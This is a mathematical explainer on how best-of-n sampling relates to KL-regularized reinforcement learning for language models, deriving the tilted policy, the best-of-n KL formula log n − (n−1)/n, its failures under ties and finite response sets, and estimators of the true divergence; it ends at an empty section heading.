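# How best-of-n sampling relates to KL-regularized reinforcement learning

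## What are best-of-n sampling and KL-regularized reinforcement learning?

Best-of-n sampling and KL-regularized reinforcement learning are two ways to improve a language model's responses while keeping them close to what the model already produces. Both use a reward model, a second model that gives a numerical score to a response given its prompt. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the unchanged language model and returns the one with the highest score. KL-regularized reinforcement learning changes the model's weights so that a single response tends to score higher. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, keeps the changed model close to the original. Best-of-n sampling requires n draws for every response a user sees, while reinforcement learning requires a training run, after which one draw is enough.

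### The two procedures

The starting language model has usually been trained further on examples of good responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning. For a given prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response y. This distribution is the reference policy, π_ref (in reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a rule that selects actions). Most of the mathematics concerns one prompt at a time, so the formulas usually omit the prompt.

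The reward model's score for a response is r(y), and it typically comes from human comparisons. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed labellers two summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better. They then took the fine-tuned language model, added an output layer that returns a single number, and trained it to minimize the average of

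−log σ(r(preferred summary) − r(other summary)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

This loss assumes the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that a labeller prefers one response to another is σ of the first response's score minus the second's. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if the first is one point higher, it is about 73%.

Best-of-n sampling draws n independent responses from π_ref and selects the one with the highest reward. Because the draws are random, the selected response is also random, and its distribution is called the best-of-n policy, π_n. This distribution is well defined even though no set of weights encodes it. When n = 1, π_n is the same as π_ref. Increasing n raises the average reward and moves π_n further from π_ref.

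KL divergence puts a number on "further":

KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio, which is how many times as likely π is to produce a response as π_ref is. The divergence is the average of this ratio's natural logarithm over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is infinite if π can produce a response that π_ref cannot.

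A toy model from Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, makes the arithmetic easy. It has only two responses, equally likely, one with reward 0 and one with reward 1. Best-of-2 returns the bad response only when both draws are bad, which happens a quarter of the time. So

KL(π_2‖π_ref) = ¾ log(0.75/0.5) + ¼ log(0.25/0.5) ≈ 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131.

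At n = 4, the probability of returning the bad response is 1/16 and the divergence is about 0.459. The divergence stays below log 2 ≈ 0.693 for every n, which is its value for a policy that always gives the good response. Swapping the arguments changes the result, since KL(π_ref‖π_2) is 0.144 while KL(π_2‖π_ref) is 0.131.

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for penalizing the KL divergence in training. The penalty deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs similar to those they had trained the reward model on. Beirami and colleagues add that a small divergence implies that the model largely keeps the abilities it had. KL divergence is a rough measure for these purposes, though. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward and still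 add to the divergence, while a tiny, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a good deal and add almost nothing to it.

### The KL-regularized objective and its solution

KL-regularized reinforcement learning looks for the policy π that maximizes

J_β(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where β > 0 sets the price of divergence. In practice, Stiennon and colleagues subtracted β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) from the reward of each sampled summary and trained on the result with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Averaged over samples, that modified reward is exactly J_β.

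The maximizer has a closed form, and the short proof that Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives is worth following, because so much else rests on it. Define

π*_β(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β),

where the sum runs over all responses and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π*_β(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

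Put this into J_β. The reward term and the penalty now both contain log π_ref(y), with opposite signs, and these cancel:

J_β(π) = β log Z + β E_π[log π*_β(y) − log π(y)] = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*_β).

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so π*_β is the unique maximizer and β log Z is the maximum value. This requires only that Z be finite, which is guaranteed if the reward has an upper bound.

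This distribution, called the tilted policy or KL-optimal policy, is the reference policy reweighted by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. As β grows without limit, the factor approaches a constant and π*_β approaches π_ref. As β shrinks towards zero, probability concentrates on the highest-scoring responses. Dymetman shows that responses tied for the highest reward keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the distribution unchanged because the constant cancels against Z. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

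The tilted policy π*_β is the ideal result of KL-regularized reinforcement learning, but a training run may not produce it, because a neural network cannot represent every distribution over responses and training may stop short of the optimum. The rewritten objective implies that a trained policy's J_β falls below the maximum by β times the policy's KL divergence from π*_β. Dymetman therefore treats KL-regularized training as distribution matching, with π*_β as the target.

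### A price or a budget

Many authors instead fix a budget Δ and ask for the policy with the highest expected reward among those with KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ Δ. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that the solution is unique and is again a tilted policy, and that the budget determines the strength of the tilt.

Every tilted policy π*_β solves the budget problem when the budget Δ equals its own divergence from the reference. If another policy within that budget had a higher expected reward, its penalty would be no larger, so its J_β would be higher, which is impossible because π*_β maximizes J_β. Conversely, with λ = 1/β, the derivative of the tilted policy's divergence with respect to λ is λ times the variance of the reward under that policy. This is positive unless all responses score the same, so the divergence increases continuously from zero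 as β falls, and each budget within its range matches exactly one β. For a finite set of responses, the range ends at −log of the total probability that π_ref gives to the top-scoring ones. Increasing the budget beyond that doesn't raise the highest achievable expected reward.

In the two-response model, the tilted policy gives the good response with probability e^(1/β)/(1 + e^(1/β)). A KL budget of 0.131 corresponds to β ≈ 0.91 and a probability of ¾, the same probability as best-of-2. This agreement means little, because with only two responses, every policy that favours the good one (short of certainty) is a tilted policy for some β. Best-of-n therefore always matches the optimum for the same KL budget in this model.

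With many prompts, how the two forms correspond depends on whether the budget applies to each prompt or to the average over prompts. Yang and colleagues and the more recent *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) impose it on each prompt separately, so the matching β generally varies from prompt to prompt. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, imposes it on the average, so a single β applies to all prompts, as in ordinary training, and the divergence is larger on some prompts than on others.

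### Ranks instead of scores

Expected reward is an awkward measure when the reward comes from comparisons. Suppose that labellers always prefer the response with the higher true reward, which is how Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) relate rewards to preferences in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*. Replacing r with g(r), where g is any strictly increasing function, then leaves every comparison unchanged, so no amount of data can distinguish r from g(r). The comparisons determine the order of the responses but not the size of the gaps between their rewards, which is what people mean when they say that preferences determine a reward only up to a monotone transformation.

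The claim depends on the labellers being consistent. If they err more often when two responses are close in reward, the frequency of split votes measures the gap. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that, given unlimited data, noisy Bradley–Terry comparisons reveal strictly more about the reward than noiseless ones. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) notes that fixing the noise distribution in advance then determines the reward up to an additive constant. Such a constant does not affect the tilted policy. But the recovered gaps are only as accurate as the assumed noise distribution, since the same vote shares would give different gaps under a different one. Gao and colleagues had no label noise in their experiments. A large reward model replaced the human labellers, and its higher-scoring response always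 counted as preferred. Gao and colleagues had to rescale their trained reward models afterwards, because such labels carry no information about the size of a gap. Treating the reward as known only up to a monotone transformation is the cautious choice for anyone who trusts the ranking more than the noise model.

Best-of-n depends only on how the rewards rank the responses, while the tilted policy also depends on the gaps between rewards. Suppose three equally likely responses have rewards 0, 1 and 2. Best-of-2 returns the top one with probability 5/9, about 0.56, and the tilted policy at β = 1 returns it with probability 0.67. If the top reward rises from 2 to 10, the ranking stays the same, so best-of-2 doesn't change, but the tilted policy now returns the top response with probability above 0.999.

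The win rate measures success by how rewards rank responses, ignoring the spacing between reward values. It is the probability that a response drawn from a policy scores higher than one drawn from π_ref for the same prompt, with ties counting half, so π_ref has a win rate of ½ against itself. The reward quantile u(y) is the share of reference responses to the same prompt that score no higher than y. The calibrated reward is the same share with ties counted at half, and it equals u when ties have probability zero. Since the calibrated reward of y is its win rate against a random reference response, a policy's win rate is the average calibrated reward of its responses. Without ties, this is the average of u. In the two-response model, best-of-2 wins outright 3/8 of the time and ties half the time, for a win rate of 5/8.

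The highest win rate attainable at each KL divergence traces a curve called the frontier. Expected reward also has a frontier, which the tilted policies trace. Gui and colleagues, assuming no ties, observe that the same derivation applies to win rate with u in place of r, so the best policies for win rate are proportional to π_ref(y) exp(u(y)/β). A policy can be close to one frontier and well below the other, so the choice of measure matters in practice. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), which studies selection with an imperfect reward model, finds best-of-n essentially optimal for win rate but suboptimal for expected reward.

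### How the comparison arose

Researchers compared the two methods several years before anyone had a theory connecting them. Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n, with n up to 2048, mainly to test their reward models. They noted in an appendix that, at equal average reward, labellers found best-of-n summaries about as good as those from reinforcement learning, although the trained policies had moved further from the reference. In *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project on answering questions with a web browser, labellers preferred best-of-64 answers to single draws from the starting model 68% of the time, and preferred the reinforcement-learning model's answers to those draws 58% of the time. Gao and colleagues plotted reward against KL divergence for both methods and found that reinforcement learning needed far more divergence for the same gain in reward.

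These results are more useful as history than as an answer to the question. Gao and colleagues ran nearly all their reinforcement learning with the KL penalty set to zero, and they advised against using KL to compare different optimization methods. By definition, no policy can have a higher expected reward than the tilted policy at the same KL divergence, yet Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that best-of-n often did better than elaborate methods designed to find that policy. The trained models must have fallen short of the optimum, but the plots could not show how close best-of-n came to it.

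That requires comparing π_n and π*_β as distributions, leaving training aside. How far is π_n from π_ref? Is log n − (n−1)/n, the formula the early studies used to place π_n on the KL axis, correct? Is π_n itself a tilted policy for some reward and some β? If not, how far below each frontier does it fall? *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) treats the size of the divergence between π_n and π*_β as a separate question, which cannot be answered from curves of reward against KL. If the two policies differ, how many draws from π_ref would it take to produce a sample from π*_β?

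## Where does the formula log n − (n−1)/n come from?

The formula log n − (n−1)/n for KL(π_n‖π_ref), the KL divergence of the best-of-n policy from the reference policy, seems to have entered the language-model literature in a footnote by Stiennon and colleagues, who gave it without a derivation. The derivation is short. Picking the response with the highest reward means picking the one with the highest reward quantile, and the quantiles of reference responses follow the same distribution for every reward model and every language model, as long as rewards don't tie.

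### The distribution of the selected response

Suppose rewards vary continuously, so that two independent draws from π_ref tie with probability zero. Let Y be a response drawn from π_ref, and let u(Y) be its quantile, the share of reference responses that score no higher. The probability that u(Y) is at most 0.3 is 30%, because the responses with quantiles up to 0.3 are the lowest-scoring 30% of responses from π_ref. The same reasoning applies to every threshold between 0 and 1, so u(Y) is uniformly distributed on that interval.

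Best-of-n therefore amounts to drawing n independent uniform numbers and keeping the response with the largest. The largest is at most t exactly when all n are at most t, which has probability t^n. The derivative, n·t^(n−1), is the density of the selected response's quantile. This density is flat for n = 1, rises linearly from 0 to 2 for n = 2, and concentrates near 1 for larger n. The mean quantile, n/(n+1), is also the win rate of best-of-n when there are no ties.

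The density of the response itself follows from a similar count. For best-of-n to return y, one of the n draws must be y and the other n − 1 must score lower. Any of the n draws can be the winner, the winner has density π_ref(y), and the others all score lower with probability u(y)^(n−1). So

π_n(y) = n · u(y)^(n−1) · π_ref(y).

As Gui and colleagues observe, this has the same general form as the tilted policy, because both multiply the reference policy by an increasing function of the reward. The function is a power of the reward's quantile for best-of-n and an exponential of the reward for the tilted policy.

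### The integral

The density ratio π_n(y)/π_ref(y) is n·u^(n−1), and its logarithm is log n + (n−1) log u. The KL divergence is the average of this logarithm over responses that best-of-n returns, whose quantile U is the largest of n uniform numbers:

KL(π_n‖π_ref) = log n + (n−1) E[log U].

Integration by parts gives the remaining expectation:

E[log U] = ∫₀¹ n u^(n−1) log u du = [u^n log u]₀¹ − ∫₀¹ u^(n−1) du = 0 − 1/n.

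The bracket vanishes at the upper end because log 1 = 0, and at the lower end because u^n shrinks to zero faster than log u falls to minus infinity. Substituting −1/n for the expectation gives

KL(π_n‖π_ref) = log n − (n−1)/n.

The values below are in nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.

| n | log n | log n − (n−1)/n |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 1.386 | 0.636 |
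| 8 | 2.079 | 1.204 |
| 16 | 2.773 | 1.835 |
| 100 | 4.605 | 3.615 |
| 1,000 | 6.908 | 5.909 |
| 60,000 | 11.002 | 10.002 |

### Why neither the reward nor the model matters

The reward and the language model enter the calculation only through u, which is uniform whichever reward and model are used. The divergence is therefore the same for every reward, language model and prompt, so averaging over prompts doesn't change it.

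Mroueh makes the same point by replacing the rewards with exponential random variables and computing the KL divergence between the largest of n such variables and a single one. The result is again log n − (n−1)/n, because applying the same strictly increasing function to both variables doesn't change the KL divergence between them.

With best-of-n, researchers can calculate the divergence directly from n. For a trained policy, they have to estimate it from samples, which Gui and colleagues warn is a hard, very high-dimensional estimation problem. Training against such an estimate can also exploit its errors.

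Because of the same property, the formula is a limited guide to response quality. If the reward model gave every possible response a fixed random score, best-of-16 would still move 1.835 nats from the reference policy, but its responses would be no better on average.

### Why the divergence grows so slowly

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 post by Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao, gives a way to guess the formula. Restricting a distribution to a subset of outcomes produces a KL divergence from the original equal to minus the log of the subset's original probability. Best-of-n roughly restricts the distribution to the top 1/n of responses, which would give a KL divergence of log n. The exact value is lower by (n−1)/n because best-of-n has no sharp cut-off and sometimes returns a response from below the top 1/n. This difference is half a nat at n = 2 and is always less than one nat.

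Doubling n adds log 2 − 1/(2n) nats to the divergence, or nearly 0.69 once n is large. Each further nat multiplies the number of draws by about e ≈ 2.72, so a divergence of k nats takes roughly e^(k+1) draws. Gao and colleagues tested best-of-n up to n = 60,000, which reached only about 10 nats. The two final reinforcement-learning policies of Stiennon and colleagues had divergences of 14 and 18 nats from their starting models. Best-of-n would need about 3.3 million draws per response to reach 14 nats and about 180 million to reach 18.

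Reinforcement learning can move further from π_ref than best-of-n because each training step starts from the policy that the previous step produced, while best-of-n always draws from π_ref, however large n is. In Gao and colleagues' experiments without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

### The density ratio never exceeds n

Since u is at most 1, the ratio n·u^(n−1) is at most n. This bound also holds when rewards tie or when there are only a few possible responses, because best-of-n can only return a response it has drawn. The probability of drawing y at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − π_ref(y))^n, which is at most n·π_ref(y).

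The same argument applies to whole categories of response. If the reference policy leaks a password once in a million responses, best-of-64 leaks one at most 64 times in a million, even if the reward model gives leaks its highest score. We can't set such a limit for the tilted policy without knowing the rewards, because a high enough reward can make even a very rare response almost certain.

There is no comparable limit on how much rarer a response can become. A response of median reward has u = ½, so best-of-16 returns it with 16·(½)^15 = 1/2048 of its original probability. The ratio equals 1 at the quantile n^(−1/(n−1)), so responses above that quantile become more likely and those below it become less likely. The quantile is 0.5 for n = 2, about 0.63 for n = 4 and about 0.83 for n = 16.

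### The exact probabilities for a finite set of responses

A language model with a limit on response length can produce only finitely many responses, each with its own positive probability. Beirami and colleagues derive the best-of-n policy for this case, assuming that no two responses have the same reward. Let F(y) be the probability that a reference draw scores no higher than y (this is the quantile u(y) again), and let F⁻(y) be the probability that it scores strictly lower. All n draws score no higher than y with probability F(y)^n, and all n score strictly lower with probability F⁻(y)^n. The difference is the probability that the best draw is y itself:

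π_n(y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n.

If several responses share a reward, the difference is their total probability. Breaking ties at random divides that probability among them in proportion to their reference probabilities.

Take three responses with reference probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, from worst to best, and let n = 2.

| Response | π_ref | F⁻ | F | π_2 = F² − (F⁻)² | π_2/π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
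| Worst | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.81 − 0.09 = 0.72 | 1.2 |
| Best | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 | 1.9 |

The exact divergence is

0.09 log 0.3 + 0.72 log 1.2 + 0.19 log 1.9 ≈ −0.108 + 0.131 + 0.122 = 0.145,

while the formula gives 0.193. Best-of-2 makes the middle response more likely here, since it usually beats the worst one and seldom meets the best. The best response has a ratio of 1.9, just under the cap of 2.

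Each of these three responses covers an interval of quantiles as wide as its reference probability: 0 to 0.3 for the worst, 0.3 to 0.9 for the middle, and 0.9 to 1 for the best. The ratio for each response is the average of the continuous density 2u over its interval. For the middle response, 2u rises from 0.6 to 1.8, so the ratio is 1.2. Using the density at the top of the interval instead would give the middle response a probability of 2 · 0.9 · 0.6 = 1.08, which is impossible.

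This averaging is why the formula is too high. In terms of the density ratio x, the KL divergence is the average of x log x under the reference policy. Because x log x is convex, replacing a varying x with its mean over an interval can lower the total but never raise it. Gui and colleagues use this argument, an application of Jensen's inequality, to show that the continuous value is an upper bound for finite sets, which Beirami and colleagues had already proved. When every response is very unlikely, the intervals are so narrow that x hardly varies within them, and the reduction is small unless n is large.

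### Other measures of divergence

Once the density ratio is n·u^(n−1) with u uniform, other measures of divergence reduce to equally simple integrals. Mroueh works out a family of them. Reversing the arguments of the KL divergence, which he calls the forward KL, gives

KL(π_ref‖π_n) = −∫₀¹ log(n u^(n−1)) du = n − 1 − log n.

The reversed divergence, KL(π_ref‖π_n), grows in proportion to n, while KL(π_n‖π_ref) grows only with log n. The reversed divergence averages over the reference policy's responses, including the many mediocre ones that best-of-n almost never returns, and each of those contributes a large log ratio. At n = 100, the reversed divergence is 94.4 nats and KL(π_n‖π_ref) is 3.6 nats.

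The Rényi divergences form a one-parameter family that includes the ordinary KL. For an order α > 0 other than 1, the Rényi divergence is 1/(α−1) times the log of the average of the density ratio raised to the power α, taken under the reference policy. For best-of-n, that average is ∫₀¹ n^α u^(α(n−1)) du = n^α/(α(n−1)+1), so

D_α(π_n‖π_ref) = (1/(α−1)) · log[n^α/(α(n−1)+1)].

Higher orders give more weight to the responses whose probability has risen most. The expression approaches log n − (n−1)/n as α approaches 1. As α goes to infinity, it approaches log n, the logarithm of the upper bound on the density ratio.

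At α = 2, the average of the squared ratio is n²/(2n−1). Subtracting 1 gives the chi-squared divergence, (n−1)²/(2n−1), which is the average squared distance of the density ratio from 1. Mroueh's list also includes the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of responses. For best-of-n, this difference is largest for the set of responses above the quantile where the ratio passes 1. When n = 2, that set is the better half of the responses, which π_ref produces half the time and π_2 three quarters of the time.

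| Measure | Value for continuous rewards | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π_n‖π_ref) | log n − (n−1)/n | 0.193 | 0.636 | 1.835 | 3.615 |
| KL(π_ref‖π_n) | n − 1 − log n | 0.307 | 1.614 | 12.227 | 94.395 |
| Chi-squared | (n−1)²/(2n−1) | 0.333 | 1.286 | 7.258 | 49.251 |
| Total variation | n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)) | 0.250 | 0.472 | 0.779 | 0.945 |
| Squared Hellinger | 2(1−√n)²/(n+1) | 0.114 | 0.400 | 1.059 | 1.604 |

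All these values become upper bounds when the set of responses is finite. Mroueh proves this with the data-processing inequality, under which applying the same operation to samples from two distributions cannot make the distributions easier to tell apart. Here the operation turns a quantile into a response, and with finitely many responses it turns every quantile in an interval into the same response. In the three-response example, the reversed KL is 0.188 against a bound of 0.307, and the chi-squared divergence is 0.252 against a bound of 0.333.

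### From a footnote to a standard formula

Stiennon and colleagues used the formula to report the divergence of ten best-of-n policies, with n from 8 to 512 and divergences from 1.2 to 5.2 nats. They trained later reward models on comparisons that included summaries from these policies. They sampled the summaries at temperature 0.7, which makes a model's likelier words even likelier. The formula gives the divergence from the distribution being sampled, so π_ref here is the model at temperature 0.7, not at temperature 1.

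OpenAI stated that the formula is exact if the distribution has no point masses, meaning no single outcome has positive probability. In the same post, OpenAI gave an efficient estimator of the average true reward, which reuses one batch of samples for many values of n. With the formula and the estimator, a researcher can plot a curve of reward against KL from a single batch without estimating any divergence. Gao and colleagues plotted their best-of-n curves this way.

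Beirami and colleagues list six works that state the formula as an equality, including the 2020 and 2022 ones. They add that Hilton and Gao's derivation implicitly assumes each response is so unlikely that n draws rarely contain the same one twice. The post does state the condition about point masses, but no language model satisfies it, since every response a language model can produce is a point mass.

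## When is the formula wrong, and how can the true KL divergence be estimated?

For every actual language model, the formula log n − (n−1)/n overestimates the KL divergence whenever n is 2 or more. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is an upper bound for each prompt, so it is also an upper bound for the average over any distribution of prompts. The error is tiny when the model has very many unlikely responses and each gets a different reward. It becomes large when the model often repeats its best response, or when many responses share a reward.

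### The coin example

The model with two equally likely responses, one good and one bad, is the simplest case of failure. Best-of-n returns the bad one with probability 2^(−n), so the exact divergence is

KL(π_n‖π_ref) = log 2 − h(2^(−n)), with h(p) = −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p).

The function h is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p, and it shrinks to zero as p does.

| n | Exact KL | log n − (n−1)/n |
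|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.131 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 0.459 | 0.636 |
| 8 | 0.668 | 1.204 |
| 16 | 0.693 | 1.835 |
| 100 | 0.693 | 3.615 |

By n = 16, best-of-n returns the good response in all but one of 65,536 cases, so further draws barely change the result. The exact divergence therefore levels off at log 2, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

### Repeated responses and tied rewards

With continuous rewards, a further draw always has some chance of beating the best one so far. In a real model, a further draw may repeat the best response or tie with it, and then the output distribution need not change.

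Mroueh's data-processing argument extends to ties, so both effects can only lower the divergence. When there are ties, the quantile determines a reward, and a response is then drawn at random from those with that reward, in proportion to their probabilities under π_ref. Best-of-n and ordinary sampling both turn quantiles into responses this way, and the data-processing inequality also holds for random operations.

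Drawing a response given its reward doesn't change the divergence, because the response determines the reward. The divergence between the two policies therefore equals the divergence between their reward distributions. For example, a model with a billion different answers, half of them correct, has the same divergences as in the coin table if the reward depends only on correctness. This assumes that best-of-n breaks ties at random or keeps the earliest tied draw, which gives the same distribution. A tie-breaking rule such as preferring the shorter answer acts like a finer-grained reward and can raise the divergence, but never above the formula's value.

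Pass/fail rewards, for which best-of-n is also a tilted policy, are a common source of ties. Suppose that 10% of the programs a model writes pass their tests. All eight draws fail with probability 0.9^8 ≈ 0.4305, so best-of-8 returns a passing program with probability 0.5695, and

KL(π_8‖π_ref) = 0.4305 log(0.4305/0.9) + 0.5695 log(0.5695/0.1) ≈ −0.3175 + 0.9908 = 0.673.

The formula gives 1.204, nearly twice the exact value. The variety of the programs makes no difference. As n grows, the exact value approaches log 10 ≈ 2.303.

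Much of the theory, including Beirami and colleagues' own, does not cover ties in reward. In *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) cite Beirami and colleagues' result as a bound, but they assume that independent draws almost surely have different rewards when they compare best-of-n with the tilted policy on single-token outputs.

### How large the gap can be

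Beirami and colleagues' proof expresses the gap between the formula and the exact divergence as a sum over the quantile intervals, from F⁻(y) to F(y), that the responses occupy. One can write it as

gap = Σ π_n(y) · K(F⁻(y)/F(y)).

Here K(ρ) measures how unevenly the winning quantile is spread within an interval. It is the KL divergence of the density proportional to v^(n−1) from the uniform density, both on the interval from ρ to 1. Only the ratio of the endpoints matters because stretching an interval doesn't change a KL divergence. K is close to zero for a narrow interval near the top and equals the whole formula, log n − (n−1)/n, for an interval that starts at zero. Tied responses count as one response with their combined probability.

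In the program example, the failures occupy the quantiles from 0 to 0.9. At n = 8 they contribute 0.4305 × 1.204 ≈ 0.518 of the 0.531 gap. At n = 64 almost every batch contains a pass, so the failures contribute 0.004, but the passes now contribute 0.880.

If no rewards tie, Beirami and colleagues' general upper bound is

gap ≤ 2n(n−1) · exp(−H₂), with H₂ = −log Σ π_ref(y)².

H₂ is the Rényi entropy of order 2, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability. The factor exp(−H₂) is the sum of squared probabilities, which is the chance that two independent draws are the same response. A batch of n draws contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so the bound is four times the expected number of matching pairs. If every response has probability below 10⁻⁶, exp(−H₂) is also below 10⁻⁶, and at n = 100 the gap is at most 2 · 100 · 99 · 10⁻⁶ ≈ 0.02. The exact divergence is therefore between 3.595 and 3.615.

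That guarantee is very loose. With ten equally likely responses and n = 4, it bounds the gap between the formula and the exact divergence at 2.4, several times the formula's value, while the actual gap is 0.0075. For equally likely responses of probability ε, the gap is roughly (nε)²/24 when nε is small but n is not, so with a million responses and n = 100 it is about 4 · 10⁻¹⁰. The proof needs n²ε to be small, which makes repeats rare, but a few repeats have little effect on the formula's accuracy. In Beirami and colleagues' plots for 10 to 10,000 equally likely responses, the exact divergence departs from the formula only when n is close to the number of responses.

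The bound fails if one ignores ties, so the squared probabilities in it must be those of the distinct rewards. In the earlier example, they sum to 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Suppose each program in that example has probability below 10⁻⁶. Using the programs' own probabilities would then give a bound of about 0.0001 on the gap at n = 8, but the actual gap is 0.531.

For a lower bound, Beirami and colleagues keep only the term of the highest-scoring response. If that response has probability ε under π_ref, then

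gap ≥ (1 − (1−ε)^n) · K(1−ε),

which is about log(nε) − 1 once nε is large. The reason is that best-of-n cannot make any response more than 1/ε times as likely as before. The ratio is greatest for the top response, whose probability can rise from ε to 1 at most. The divergence therefore never exceeds log(1/ε), however large n becomes. With ε = 0.01 and n = 1,000, it is at most log 100 ≈ 4.605, and the formula gives 5.909.

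A common response makes the formula inaccurate at large n only if it scores well. Suppose a model gives one stock reply half the time and otherwise never repeats itself. If the stock reply is the worst response, the gap between the formula and the true KL divergence at n = 16 is 0.00003, because best-of-16 hardly ever returns it. If it is the best response, the gap is 1.142. The H₂ bound is 120 in both cases.

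Beirami and colleagues also extend their bound to blockwise best-of-n, which generates n candidate continuations of a fixed number of tokens, keeps the best, and repeats from there. Its KL divergence is at most the formula's value times the expected number of blocks. For five blocks with n = 4, the bound is 5 × 0.636 ≈ 3.18 nats, about what the formula gives for choosing among 64 whole responses.

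### An estimate from the returned response

The exact divergence depends on the probabilities and rewards of all possible responses, which nobody can list for a real model. But a language model does report the probability of any response it has produced, as the product of its token probabilities. Beirami and colleagues base their estimator on this one number, ε = π_ref(y), for the response y that best-of-n returns:

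d_n(ε) = (1−ε)^n · [log n + (n−1) log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + (1−(1−ε)^n) · log[(1−(1−ε)^n)/ε].

This is the exact divergence for a hypothetical model whose best response has probability ε and whose other responses each have a vanishingly small probability. The bracket multiplied by (1−ε)^n covers those other responses, and the last term covers the best one. d_n(ε) is close to the formula when ε is close to zero, and is zero when ε = 1.

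To use it, one runs best-of-n, computes the returned response's probability at the same sampling temperature, evaluates d_n, and averages over many runs. Both responses in the coin example have ε = 0.5, so at n = 4 every run gives the same estimate:

d_4(0.5) = 0.0625 × (−1.443) + 0.9375 × 0.629 ≈ 0.499.

The exact KL divergence is 0.459, and the formula gives 0.636. Beirami and colleagues also consider a simpler estimator, log[(1−(1−ε)^n)/ε], whose average is provably an upper bound on the KL divergence. It gives 0.629 here. For very unlikely responses it approaches log n, which is too high by (n−1)/n.

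The estimate from a single run can be far from the average. One of Beirami and colleagues' test cases has five responses. The best has probability 10⁻⁴, and the other four are equally likely. At n = 1,000, best-of-n finds the best response in about 9.5% of runs. The estimate is 5.91 in those runs and 1.39 in nearly all the others. The average is 1.82, which matches the exact divergence to two decimals, but five runs would probably all give 1.39. Since each estimate lies between zero and the formula's value, its standard deviation is at most half that value. At n = 100, averaging 400 runs therefore brings the standard error below 0.1.

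### Is the estimate always high enough?

Beirami and colleagues prove that d_n is an upper bound on the divergence if ε is the probability of the highest-scoring response that the model can produce. But in practice one knows only the response that best-of-n returned. They conjecture that the average of d_n over returned responses is still an upper bound, and report that tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical experiments support this.

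As of October 2026, no proof of the conjecture seems to have been published, but one follows quickly from identities in the paper's appendix. The formula exceeds d_n(ε) by (1−(1−ε)^n)·K(1−ε), which is at most K(1−ε). It exceeds the exact divergence by the average of K(F⁻(y)/F(y)) over returned responses. Since F⁻(y) = F(y) − ε and F(y) is at most 1, the ratio F⁻(y)/F(y) equals 1 − ε/F(y), which is at most 1 − ε. K decreases as its argument rises, so K(F⁻(y)/F(y)) is at least K(1−ε) for every response. Averaging over returned responses then shows that the exact divergence is at most the average estimate, as conjectured.

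We still need to show that K decreases as ρ increases. Rescaling the interval from ρ to 1 onto the interval from 0 to 1 makes the density proportional to (c+s)^(n−1), where s is the position in the rescaled interval and c = ρ/(1−ρ), which increases with ρ. The derivative of K with respect to c is the covariance, under this density, of (n−1)/(c+s) and (n−1) log(c+s). For n ≥ 2, the first falls and the second grows as s rises, so their covariance is negative.

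The inequality still holds when rewards tie, but the estimator does not account for ties. If each passing or failing program is very unlikely on its own, d_8 gives 1.204, the same as the formula, when the true divergence is 0.673. With a pass/fail reward, it is better to estimate the success rate for each prompt and compute the divergence directly.

*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) gives an estimator that needs only the rewards. It applies to soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n draws at random with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β). The estimate is log n minus the entropy of those selection probabilities, and its average over batches is an upper bound on the policy's divergence from π_ref. In a toy problem with 1,000 possible outputs, averaging over 16 batches was enough for a reliable upper bound. Phan and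 colleagues also derive a lower bound from additional draws, so the two bounds bracket the true value.

Ordinary best-of-n is the limit of the soft version as β goes to zero. In that limit, if k of the n draws share the top reward, the estimate becomes log(n/k). For the programs at n = 8, this averages about 1.04, which improves on the original formula's 1.204 without using any program's probability. But when rewards never tie, the estimate is always log n, which is worse than the original formula.

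### Tests on a language model

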